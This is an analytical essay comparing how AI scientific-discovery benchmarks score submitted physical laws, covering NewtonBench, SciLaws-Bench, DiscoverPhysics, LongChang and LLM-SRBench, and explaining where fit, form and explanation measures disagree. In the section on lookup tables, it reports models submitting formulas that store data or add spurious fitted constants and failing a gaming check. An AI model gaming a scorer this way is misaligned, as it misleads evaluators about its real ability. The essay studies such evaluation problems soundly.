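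Suppose a rubric for the gravity example requires a force that is never negative, falls with distance, tends to zero far away and is proportional to each mass. A, B and D would all score 4/4. C would score 3/4. Its force is positive between r = 1 and r = 10 but tends to a negative value, so it would fail only the requirement about the limit. The rubric distinguishes B from C, unlike a 10% tolerance test within the data range, but it does not distinguish the hidden law from Newton's.

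Requirements like these are most useful when several formulas are consistent with the data. One task concerns the proton's form factor, which describes how electric charge is distributed inside the proton. The training data stop at a squared momentum transfer of 1.83, and the test data run from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried six kinds of formula that fitted the training data about equally well, but their predictions at 5.85 ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. The formula it submitted, which starts at 1 and falls steadily, met every requirement and had the third-best fit of the 14 models.

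Validity does not guarantee a good fit. On the same task, seven other models met every requirement but scored zero for fit, which means their error was at least twice that of the best published formula.

### Lookup tables and excess constants

Another task concerns how readily gold nuclei capture neutrons of different energies. Capture becomes much more likely near certain energies, called resonances, which appear as peaks in the data. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula of any model, with about 54% of the error of the best published formula. But its formula has a second peak near 47 electronvolts that is not in the data, so its predictions near that energy would be badly wrong. The extra peak may have improved the fit because it adds constants and its flanks can change the curve at energies well away from its centre.

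This formula met two of its five requirements, which would have given it a validity score of 0.4, but it got 0 because it failed the check for gaming.

That check is the same for every task. It rejects submissions that contain large arrays of numbers, lookup tables, averages copied from the data, or too many fitted constants. The proton task has only 37 training points, so a function could store them all and fit them perfectly without expressing a law.

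The share of tasks on which a model failed the check varies widely:

| Tasks failed | Models |
|---|---|
| 9.3% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 6.8% | Kimi K3 |
| 5.1% | GLM-5.2 |
| 4.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4-mini |
| 3.4% | Qwen3.7-Max, GPT-5-mini |
| 2.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1.7% | GPT-5.5, GPT-4o-mini |
| 0.8% | GPT-6, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
| 0.0% | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash |

Over 118 tasks, these figures correspond to between 0 and 11 failures. Each failure scores zero for validity on that task, so a few of them can change a ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 74.6% for validity and GPT-6 averaged 82.9%. If Gemini's 11 rejected submissions had scored as well as its others, its average would have been about 82%.

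Limiting the number of constants is a crude way to tell a law from an equation that only stores the data. The proton task allows eight, the same number as in the published formula that submissions have to beat. A polynomial with eight coefficients meets the limit even if it explains nothing about protons, and a better theory with nine constants could fail.

The requirements also reflect the views in the papers they come from, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this literature may not capture everything that matters scientifically. Accepted constraints are sometimes wrong. A rubric based on nineteenth-century mechanics would have required velocities to add, so special relativity would have lost a mark. In the simulator version, Huang and colleagues avoid this conflict with the hidden laws by screening each one against the same constraints. NewtonBench could not use such a rubric because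 many of its laws were deliberately altered to break physical principles.

### Explanations in DiscoverPhysics

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) require an explanation as well as a working law. They argue that a formula can fit observations long before anyone understands them. Their example is the Lorentz transformations, which physicists had before Einstein derived them from the constancy of the speed of light.

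The benchmark, released in May 2026, has 22 simulated worlds, 11 of them public. Each contains particles that move under an unfamiliar law. In one world the force fades exponentially with distance, in another it periodically changes sign, and in a third some of the particles that exert it are invisible. An agent gets up to 16 rounds to place test particles and receive noisy measurements of their motion. It then submits a short explanation in plain words and a Python function that predicts motion, with up to five constants for the scorer to refit.

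A submission passes if it meets two conditions:

- Its squared error on new, noise-free trajectories, divided by their variance, is below 0.1.
- Claude Opus 4.6, which marks the explanation from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by experts, gives it at least 9 (reported as 0.9).

Wiemann and colleagues describe the error limit as 10%, but it applies to squared error, so a typical miss can be as large as 32% of the spread of the trajectories.

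Two of the 11 models did far better than the rest, and their order depends on the measure:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average normalised error | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Average explanation score | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Worlds passed in one attempt | 21.7% | 26.4% |
| Worlds passed in five attempts | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Runs that met the error condition (public worlds) | 64% | 45% |

GPT-5.5 predicted better, but Claude Opus 4.7 passed more worlds (11 versus 8 in five attempts). Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then tune its constants. Its error kept falling with more rounds, but its explanations did not improve significantly after the fourth round.

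The average explanation scores are too close to separate the two models, since each has a standard error of 0.03. The difference in passes comes from how often a score of 0.9 coincided with a low error, so it depends on the two thresholds. Wiemann and colleagues call the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and also report the averages.

The explanation threshold can separate answers that fit the same description in the rubric. In the world with the fading force, full marks require the right kind of force, the right role for each particle's charge, and a fading distance between 1 and 4 (the true value is 2). Scores from 7 to 9 share one description: the answer has the right kind of force but misses a quantitative detail or confuses the roles. An explanation that fits this description passes with a 9 and fails with an 8, and the rubric has no criterion for choosing between them.

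In another world, the force comes from a fractional Laplacian, a generalisation of the operator behind Newtonian gravity. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B submitted a correct inverse-square force with a constant of about 0.16, and its mean squared error was only 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation half marks (0.5) because the explanation missed the fractional operator and what the judge called the slower decay of the force.

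This verdict is doubtful. In the benchmark's two-dimensional worlds, the square root of the Laplacian produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or 0.159. The tiny error suggests that the hidden force was of this kind. If so, the model had the right force, and more measurements of the particle's motion could not have revealed the operator, because the force alone determines that motion. The remark about slower decay would also be wrong, because ordinary gravity in these worlds falls off only as 1/r.

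The judge was more flexible in a world with an outward push that grows with distance, like the expansion of the universe. It gave Claude Opus 4.7 full marks for describing the push correctly, even though the model didn't use the rubric's term, "Hubble flow."

The judge also comes from the same model family as the leading model. Wiemann and colleagues point out that it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher when the agents had 2, 4 or 8 rounds, and Claude's higher only when they had 16. That rules out a very large bias, but a small constant bonus for Claude could still have produced the same pattern and raised some of its explanations above the 0.9 threshold.

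The error condition can also reject correct laws. In a world with an inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the right force but failed the condition. One of the test particles heads straight for the source, where the force grows without limit, and the submitted code handled that part of the path differently from the simulator.

### Good explanations of wrong equations

An explanation score alone would be a poor substitute for checking the equation. In SCIGAME, Zhao and colleagues tested models on altered laws from recent papers. When GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own experiments, it averaged 0.815 out of 1 for its explanations but only 0.060 for its predictions. For a single run, a prediction score of 0.060 means the errors average about 16 times the permitted size. The model met the strictest standard in 1.4% of runs.

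One reason is that the judge gives marks for describing how the inputs affect the output, for a correct comparison or scaling consequence, and for staying within the evidence. A description can often state the direction of an effect correctly without the formula. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.576 on these altered laws without any observations, although it was judging its own explanations.

### Evidence in LongChang

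Neither a good fit nor a good explanation shows how a system arrived at its law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongChang, which tests that process directly. The system explores a simulated room of balls and boxes for up to 100 turns. It can push, throw and hold objects and build instruments such as a pendulum. Its instructions are to explore freely and report what it learns, with no mention of altered physics.

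In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law differs from ordinary physics. In one scene, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, a northward force acts on a red ball but stops for ten seconds whenever the system pushes or throws something. The remaining scene is a control with ordinary physics.

GPT-6.1-Sol judges each report in two ways:

- **Correctness:** the report identifies the altered law, the objects it applies to, its conditions and any constants that the system could have measured.
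- **Support:** the recorded experiments justify every claim in the report, at the level of certainty it expresses.

A discovery must pass both checks, because a correct hypothesis can pass the first without any evidence, and a report of ordinary or partial findings can pass the second without recovering the law. The final report may include only interpretations that the system wrote down while exploring, so the system cannot invent a rationale afterwards.

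One scene gives an example of good evidence. A red ball and a blue ball swap colours whenever they collide. After two collisions, GPT-6 Astra had two explanations: the balls swap colours, or each ball flips between red and blue. It then made two red balls collide. Both stayed red, which fits swapping and rules out flipping.

Yang and colleagues tested 12 models. The percentages match three runs per scene, or 42 runs per model with altered physics:

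| Model | Correct | Supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% (8 runs) | 97.6% (41) | 16.7% (7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% (7) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% (16) | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found nearly the same number of laws, but only GPT-6 Astra made any discoveries. Across all 12 models, 25 reports had the right law and seven counted as discoveries.

Modest claims are easy to support. One of GPT-6 Astra's reports showed that the red balls it tested attract each other, but not how the force depends on distance or whether the force applies to other red balls. That report was supported but not correct. When Yang and colleagues gave the model an explicit task and a clue, its rate of correct reports rose from 19.0% to 31.0%, while its rate of supported reports stayed at 97.6%. The model's score was limited by its ability to find the complete law rather than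 its ability to justify its claims.

Claude Opus 5's zero is harder to interpret. The support check covers the whole report, so one careless claim about a bounce can fail a report whose law was well tested. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of passing, a report with five claims would pass 59% of the time and one with 20 claims only 12%. Claude Opus 5 explored for 86 turns on average, more than twice as long as GPT-6 Astra, so its reports may have contained more claims. Judging the evidence for the law separately would show whether the law or some other claim caused the failures.

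The choice of judge may also partly explain the support rates. The judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, is an OpenAI model, as are GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the highest support rates of the 12 models. Their reports may have been more careful, but Yang and colleagues used no human annotators, so nobody has measured how often the judge is wrong or whether it favours OpenAI models. They note that such judges may endorse unsupported findings.

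The control scene has no hidden law, but a system that expects one may still find one. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 control reports (36.1%) for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary motion without support. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a decorative grey tile had less friction than the floor. It had given the ball equal pushes on both surfaces, but the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference in its motion.

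The judge rejected all three control reports from GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. So Claude Opus 5's failures on support do not mean it habitually invents laws. Control scenes would be useful in other benchmarks too, since a task that asks for a hidden law reveals that there is one.

### Is a correct equation enough?

In a benchmark, the scorer knows the hidden law, but a scientist who uses the same system on an open problem has to rely on the evidence. A correct equation that came from a guess, memory or a leaked answer gives that scientist no reason to trust the system's next equation. On this view, a score that counts a lucky guess as a discovery overstates what the system can do.

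Requiring support beyond the equation matters more when the law is easy to guess. NewtonBench's altered laws are so hard to guess that a correct equation is good evidence of inference by itself. "Heavier objects fall more slowly" is much easier to guess, although LongChang's judge also requires the conditions and measurable constants.

Extra conditions depend on somebody's idea of a good answer and on a judge's ability to apply it, so a program should do the checking where possible. To check evidence, it could fit rival laws to the measurements that the agent actually made. Suppose the hidden law is that gravitational force falls off as r^1.5, and an agent measures the force only between r = 1 and r = 1.1. An inverse-square law with a refitted constant would stay within about 2.5% of the agent's data. With noise of a few percent, the data would barely favour an exponent of 1.5 over 2, however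 confidently the agent reported its result. This test doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's prose, but it works only against the rivals that the designers think to include.

### What two conditions do to a headline rate

The share of submissions that meet two conditions cannot exceed the lower of the two separate rates. It can be much lower, depending on how much the successes overlap. If half of a model's submissions meet one condition and half meet the other, the combined rate can be anything from 0% to 50%. GPT-6 Astra's overlap in LongChang was the smallest possible, because its one unsupported report was also one of its eight correct ones.

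The effect is larger in DiscoverPhysics. GPT-5.5 met the error condition in 64% of its runs on the public worlds, but it met both the error and explanation conditions in 21.7% of attempts across all 22 worlds. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are 45% and 26.4%. The 22 worlds include private ones that may be harder, so the explanation condition may not account for the whole drop.

A combined rule also changes which mistakes the scorer makes. Suppose that 20 of 100 submissions deserve to pass, and that each of two checks wrongly fails 5% of these and wrongly passes 10% of the rest. Either check alone would pass 27 submissions, eight of them wrongly. If their errors are independent, requiring both checks passes about 19 submissions, on average fewer than one of them wrongly, but fails about two deserving submissions instead of one. This is worthwhile when correct answers are rare, but the benefit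 shrinks if both checks tend to accept the same wrong answers.

Allowing several attempts makes false passes more likely. In DiscoverPhysics, a world counts as passed in five attempts if any one of them meets both the prediction and explanation conditions, so the judge has up to five chances to pass a wrong explanation. If a model always predicts well but never understands a world, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of its explanations, the model will pass that world 23% of the time.

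A combined rate of zero also does not show why a system failed, so the separate rates are needed to interpret it. Neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Opus 5 made any discoveries in LongChang, but GPT-5.6 Luna never found the complete law, while Claude Opus 5 found it seven times and its evidence never satisfied the judge.

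## Where the measures disagree

The same submission often scores well on one of the measures described so far and poorly on another. This table shows the results for the four gravity submissions, with D's constant fitted to the forces (k′ = 1.14k).

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of conflict | wrong constant | near-miss exponent | flexible form | familiar law |
| Exact equivalence | fail | fail | fail | fail |
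| Equivalence, only exponents fixed | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Equivalence, all numbers free, two-way | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Edit distance (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |
| NMSE | 4.2 | 0.00009 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| RMSLE | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Every error within 10% | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Error at r = 30 | +200% | −7% | −145% | −79% |
| Validity rubric | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

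A ranks first or ties for first on every row about form, but ranks last or ties for last on every row about predictions. Refitting its one constant would remove this disagreement.

B makes the best predictions of the four but fails every measure that requires exponents to match. B and C both pass the tolerance test, but C has the worst possible edit distance. D ties with B on edit distance and meets every requirement in the validity rubric but fails the tolerance test.

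Similar conflicts appear in published results, although the cause is often harder to identify there.

### LLM-SR and LaSR

Shojaee and colleagues tested two search methods whose order depends on the measure: LLM-SR, whose skeletons come from a language model, and LaSR, which combines the evolutionary search of PySR with a language model that picks out ideas shared by successful formulas. These are their results on LLM-SRBench's 111 transformed problems:

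| Method | Language model | Symbolic accuracy | Accuracy at τ = 0.1 | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR | GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% | 39.6% | 0.0091 |
| LLM-SR | Llama-3.1-8B | 30.6% | 38.6% | 0.0101 |
| LaSR | GPT-3.5-turbo | 12.6% | 47.7% | 0.0015 |
| LLM-SR | GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.8% | 10.8% | 0.1449 |
| LaSR | GPT-4o-mini | 6.3% | 50.5% | 0.0011 |
| LaSR | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% | 45.9% | 0.0021 |

With GPT-4o-mini, LLM-SR leads by 25 percentage points on symbolic accuracy, but LaSR leads by 11 on the tolerance test. Nine of the 15 possible pairs among the six rows change order between these two measures. The tolerance test and NMSE, which both measure prediction error, rank all six rows identically, so the disagreement is between recovering the law's form and predicting accurately.

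With GPT-4o-mini, LaSR passed the tolerance test on 56 problems but had the right form on only seven, so at least 49 of its passes came from formulas that GPT-4o judged different from the hidden law. LLM-SR passed on 44 problems and had the right form on 35, so as few as nine of its passes may have had the wrong form. These counts are converted from percentages.

The likely reason is that these problems are rearranged textbook physics. A language model that writes a whole formula from a description of the variables can use physics it learned in training. LaSR relies more on an evolutionary search, which changes formulas piece by piece to reduce their error. The choice of language model also matters, since LaSR leads on both measures with GPT-3.5-turbo.

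The order reverses on the 25 materials problems. With GPT-4o-mini, LaSR has higher symbolic accuracy than LLM-SR (28% to 20%) but lower tolerance accuracy (72% to 88%). LLM-SR's NMSE is also nearly 2,900 times smaller than LaSR's.

LLM-SR with Llama-3.1-8B had the widest gap, with 88% tolerance accuracy and 4% symbolic accuracy. It passed the tolerance test on about 22 problems and the symbolic test on one, so at least 21 formulas predicted every test point to within 10% but were judged to have the wrong form. Errors by the judge probably explain only a few of these, since GPT-4o disagreed with people on 5.4% of the validation sample. Most are more likely to resemble submission C. The laws give stress as a fairly smooth function of strain and temperature, and a skeleton with up to ten adjustable parameters can fit such a function closely without having its form.

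Shojaee and colleagues suggest that different strategies may suit different problems, but the evidence for this on the materials problems is weak. LaSR leads in symbolic accuracy by about two problems with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, and by about one with Llama-3.1-8B. Its lead with all three models makes the pattern more credible, but the three comparisons use the same 25 laws.

A method's design can favour prediction over form. The method of Saveliev and colleagues builds an equation as a weighted sum of terms that a language model proposes. By default, it keeps the six terms that contribute most to accuracy and adjusts only their weights, not the numbers inside them. If the hidden law has two terms, the other four can remain as small corrections. If the law contains a decay rate that the language model never proposes, several wrong terms may add up to a good approximation. These effects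 may help explain why, on biology problems, the method passed the out-of-domain tolerance test far more often than it found the right form.

The opposite conflict, where a submission has the right form but predicts poorly, is rarer in LLM-SRBench. Symbolic accuracy exceeds tolerance accuracy for only five of the 12 combinations of method and language model on the transformed problems, always by less than two points, and for none on the synthetic problems. LLM-SR and LaSR both fit constants to the data, so they produce few submissions like A.

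### Coulomb's law in NewtonBench

NewtonBench's agents have to supply their own constants, and both kinds of conflict appear there. Zheng and colleagues report these results for GPT-5 without a code interpreter on the altered versions of Coulomb's law. Each cell gives symbolic accuracy and RMSLE over four runs on each of three laws.

| Laws | Simulator returns the force | Simple system | Complex system |
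|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100%, 0.0 | 100%, 5.2 | 91.7%, 2.1 |
| Medium | 100%, 0.0 | 16.7%, 0.0 | 66.7%, 1.8 |
| Hard | 100%, 0.0 | 8.3%, 0.0 | 16.7%, 2.9 |

In the simple system, GPT-5 found the right form in all 12 runs on the easy laws, but its RMSLE was 5.2. It found the right form in only one of 12 runs on the hard laws, with an RMSLE of 0.0. The paper doesn't explain either result, but the laws and the scoring rules suggest some causes.

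The three easy laws are k·q1·q2/r³, k·(q1·q2)³/r² and k·q1³·q2/r². The judge ignores the value of k, so if its verdicts are right, only k can be wrong. For large forces, an RMSLE of 5.2 means an error of about a factor of 180. If some runs had the right constant, the others were off by even more.

GPT-5 had no such trouble when the simulator returned the force directly. In the simple system, it has to work back to the force through two other equations with a total of eight operations. Losing a constant factor along the way would multiply every force by the same amount but leave the form of the law unchanged. A code interpreter didn't prevent the problem, as symbolic accuracy stayed at 100% while the RMSLE rose to 11.4.

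The three hard laws are k·q1·q2·(q1 + q2)/r^e, k·q2²·(q1 + q2)³/r² and k·q1³·q2²/r^e, where e is Euler's number. The test distances run from 0.1 to 10, and the paper rounds RMSLE to one decimal place. If the rest of the law is right, replacing e with any exponent from about 2.69 to 2.75 gives an RMSLE below 0.05, which rounds to 0.0, but the judge's instructions call for rejecting 2.7, 2.72 and 2.75.

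Near misses for e can't be the whole explanation, because one of the hard laws doesn't contain e. The medium laws show the same pattern, with two correct forms in 12 runs and an RMSLE of 0.0, although their exponents of r are 2, 2 and 2.5. GPT-5 may have submitted other near misses, such as 2.02 for 2, or the judge may have rejected correct answers.

The disagreement is unlikely to come from small forces, which can keep RMSLE low even when predictions are wrong. GPT-4.1 had an RMSLE of 3.3 on the same hard tasks, so bad predictions do raise RMSLE there. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an RMSLE of 0.0 but 0% symbolic accuracy. Strong models therefore seem to predict these forces well but get the form of the law wrong. Reading GPT-5's 11 rejected submissions would show why.

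### An easy test for wrong decay laws

A model can have a low RMSLE and a low symbolic accuracy without having come close to the law. On the easy versions of radioactive decay, GPT-4.1-mini had an RMSLE of 0.0 in all three settings but never found the right form.

The test points explain much of this. Their decay constants λ range from 0.001 to 0.1 and their times t from 0.01 to 10. In the middle of those ranges, at λ = 0.01 and t = 0.32, all three easy laws predict that less than 0.2% of the atoms have decayed, so a submission that left out decay would be almost exactly right. The laws differ substantially at the largest values of λ and t, but few test points lie there, and the outlier filter may remove some of those.

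The medium laws also raise the initial number of atoms, N0, to a power such as 1.2 or 1.4, which changes the output at almost every test point. GPT-4.1-mini's RMSLE on these laws was between 0.6 and 1.1. So GPT-5's RMSLE of 0.0 on Coulomb's law probably reflects a good approximation, while GPT-4.1-mini's 0.0 on decay probably reflects an undemanding test.

### Noise lowers one measure and not the other

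Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini at four noise levels, up to 0.1. Its symbolic accuracy fell by 12% to 16% at a level of 0.0001 and kept falling as the noise increased, while RMSLE stayed fairly stable. A code interpreter did not make the model more robust.

Near-miss exponents like B's would produce this pattern, because they fail on form but barely raise the average RMSLE.

Whether the agent could have avoided these failures depends on how the noise works, which the paper does not make clear. If 0.0001 is a fraction of each reading, two readings at distances r and 2r determine the exponent to within about 0.0002. The agent could then safely round its estimate to 1.5, and a wrong exponent would be the agent's mistake. If 0.0001 is a fixed amount in the units of the output, the noise is three times as large as the force between two masses of 2 at distance 4. The agent would then have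 to choose larger masses or shorter distances to learn anything about the exponent.

### Agreement on averages but not on tasks

These conflicts nearly disappear in averages over all the tasks. Without a code interpreter, NewtonBench's 11 models rank in the same order by average symbolic accuracy as by average RMSLE, from GPT-5 (75.9% symbolic accuracy) to GPT-4.1-mini (5.1%). With an interpreter, only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash swap places.

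Huang and colleagues' results for models from late 2026 show the same contrast. The correlation between fit and structural recovery is 0.83 across models but only 0.06 across tasks for GPT-6. Removing GPT-4o-mini, an outlier that came last on both measures, leaves the correlation across models at 0.83.

Both figures can be correct because the correlation of 0.83 is between models' average scores on the two measures, while the correlation of 0.06 is between GPT-6's scores on individual tasks. Suppose each model has a general level of ability that affects both scores, and these levels have a standard deviation of 8 points across models. Suppose also that each score on each task varies around that level with a standard deviation of 30 points, independently of the other score. A single model's two scores would then be uncorrelated across tasks. But averaging over 118 tasks reduces the standard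 deviation from 30 points to about 3, so the models' averages would differ mainly because of ability, and the expected correlation between their averages on the two measures would be about 0.9.

Two tasks show how one model's scores can go in opposite directions. In both, GPT-5.5 submitted one formula for the real data and another for the simulator.

The Keeling curve records the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide. On the real data, GPT-5.5 combined a cubic trend with three yearly cycles and scored 0.78 for fit, which means its error was less than half that of the best published formula. In the simulator, the hidden law was an exponential rise, A + B·exp(k·(t − T0)). GPT-5.5 fitted an exponential but then submitted a quadratic, which scored only 0.25 for structure because it captured the trend but not the exponential form.

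The quadratic describes the measurements reasonably well. An exponential with the same slope and curvature in 2000 grows about 1.5% a year. Between 1958 and 2026, the best-fitting quadratic stays within about 0.6 parts per million (ppm) of that exponential, while the concentration rises by more than 100 ppm. Noise in the readings may hide the difference, but the curves would separate over a longer period.

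The Sellmeier task concerns the refractive index n of crystals at different wavelengths λ. In the simulator, GPT-5.5 compared several families of formula on 14 crystals and submitted the exact hidden form, n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + D·λ². On the real data, it submitted a series in powers of λ and scored 0.21 for fit, which means its error was about 1.6 times that of the best published formula.

GPT-5.5 thus had a high fit score and a low structure score on one task, and the reverse on the other. Results like these cancel out in a correlation across tasks, and a model's averages would be much the same if both high scores had been on the same task.

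### Fit and scientific validity

The comparison between fit and validity in SciLaws-Bench is more direct because each submission receives both scores. For every pair of models with unequal fit scores on the same task, Huang and colleagues checked whether the better-fitting submission also had the higher validity score, counting ties on validity as half an agreement. Agreement was 53.6% over 9,279 pairs, where 50% would mean no relationship.

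Counting ties as half pulls the figure towards 50%, and ties are probably common because a typical rubric has only six or seven items. If half of the pairs were ties, the better-fitting submission would be more valid in about 57% of the remaining pairs, which is still a weak relationship. In the proton task, for example, several models with a fit score of zero had full marks for validity, so a better-fitting submission could at best tie with them on validity.

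Agreement rises to 66.4% when the fit scores differ by at least 0.4. A very poor fit is therefore some evidence that a formula is invalid, but a small advantage in fit is almost no help in judging validity.

An experiment with GPT-5.4-mini shows that a system can often improve on one measure without doing worse on the other, even though agreement between the two is low. The model produced 20 formulas for each task, and the researchers divided them into groups of five. The model then picked the best formula in each group without seeing any scores. In 60% of cases, it missed a formula that was at least as good as its pick on both measures and better on at least one.

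### Faults of a measure and differences in achievement

Two measures sometimes disagree because they test different achievements, and sometimes because one of them responds to something irrelevant. One way to detect the second problem is to change a detail that doesn't affect whether the submission is right, such as the units, the notation or the number of test points. If a measure's result changes, the disagreement is at least partly due to a flaw in that measure.

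By this test, part of A's conflict is a fault of RMSLE, which changes with the units of force even though the submission is equally wrong in any units. A's failure on the tolerance test is real, because relative error doesn't depend on units. A has the right form but makes bad predictions, so both verdicts are correct. The same applies to GPT-5 on the easy Coulomb laws. Its results would help a physicist who wants to know how the force depends on distance, but not an engineer who needs the size of the force.

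C's exact edit distance means little because it varies with notation. But C is not equivalent to the hidden law in any notation, even though it is accurate between r = 1 and r = 10 whatever units are used. It is a good approximation with the wrong form. The same is probably true of most of the 21 materials formulas that passed on prediction but failed on form.

The choice of test points is harder to classify, because every law is meant for some range of conditions. The decay test is weak for distinguishing between decay laws, since most of its points involve little decay, but those points suit someone who only needs to know how many atoms remain after a short time.

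Whether it is fair to reject a near-miss exponent, such as 2.72 in place of e, depends on the noise in the data. Rejection is fair if the data are noise-free, because the system could have measured the difference, but unfair if there is so much noise that no system could.

### When a change of measure reverses a ranking

Whether two methods swap ranks between the measures depends on what share of each method's accurate formulas also have the right form. In the comparison with GPT-4o-mini on the transformed problems, LaSR passed the tolerance test 27% more often than LLM-SR. But up to 80% of LLM-SR's passes had the right form, compared with at most 13% of LaSR's. This difference outweighs LaSR's lead in passes, so LLM-SR ranks higher when formulas must also have the right form.

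On the materials problems, LLM-SR had about 22 passes and LaSR about 18. At most 23% of LLM-SR's passes and at most 39% of LaSR's had the right form. The order reverses again, but a different result on one or two problems would remove the difference in symbolic accuracy.

Rankings are more stable when one system is better at most things. GPT-5 leads NewtonBench on both measures, and GPT-6 leads SciLaws-Bench on fit, validity and structure. Even then, the measures can differ in how clearly they separate the leader from the next model. To compare GPT-6 with GPT-5.5, Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 118 tasks:

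| Measure | GPT-6's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 1.2 | −1.5 to 4.0 |
| Validity | 1.1 | −2.9 to 4.9 |
| Structure | 14.2 | 8.9 to 19.7 |

Only the structure measure clearly separates the two models. These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between repeated runs of the same model, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Some of the most striking changes in rank lower in the table may be due to chance. Kimi K3 is fourth on fit and tenth on structure, but the models ranked fourth to eleventh on structure are within 5.5 points of one another, and the interval for GPT-6's lead extends more than 5 points either way. Kimi K3's true rank on structure could easily be several places higher.

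GPT-5.6 Sol ranks twelfth on fit and fourth on validity. It is 7.3 points behind Kimi K3 on fit and 2.2 points ahead on validity. If the intervals for this pair are about as wide as those in the table, the difference in fit is real, but the difference in validity could be zero. Kimi K3 would then have a clear lead on fit and be nearly tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on validity, so the reversal in their ranks may not be real. The reversal between the top two models in DiscoverPhysics is similarly uncertain.
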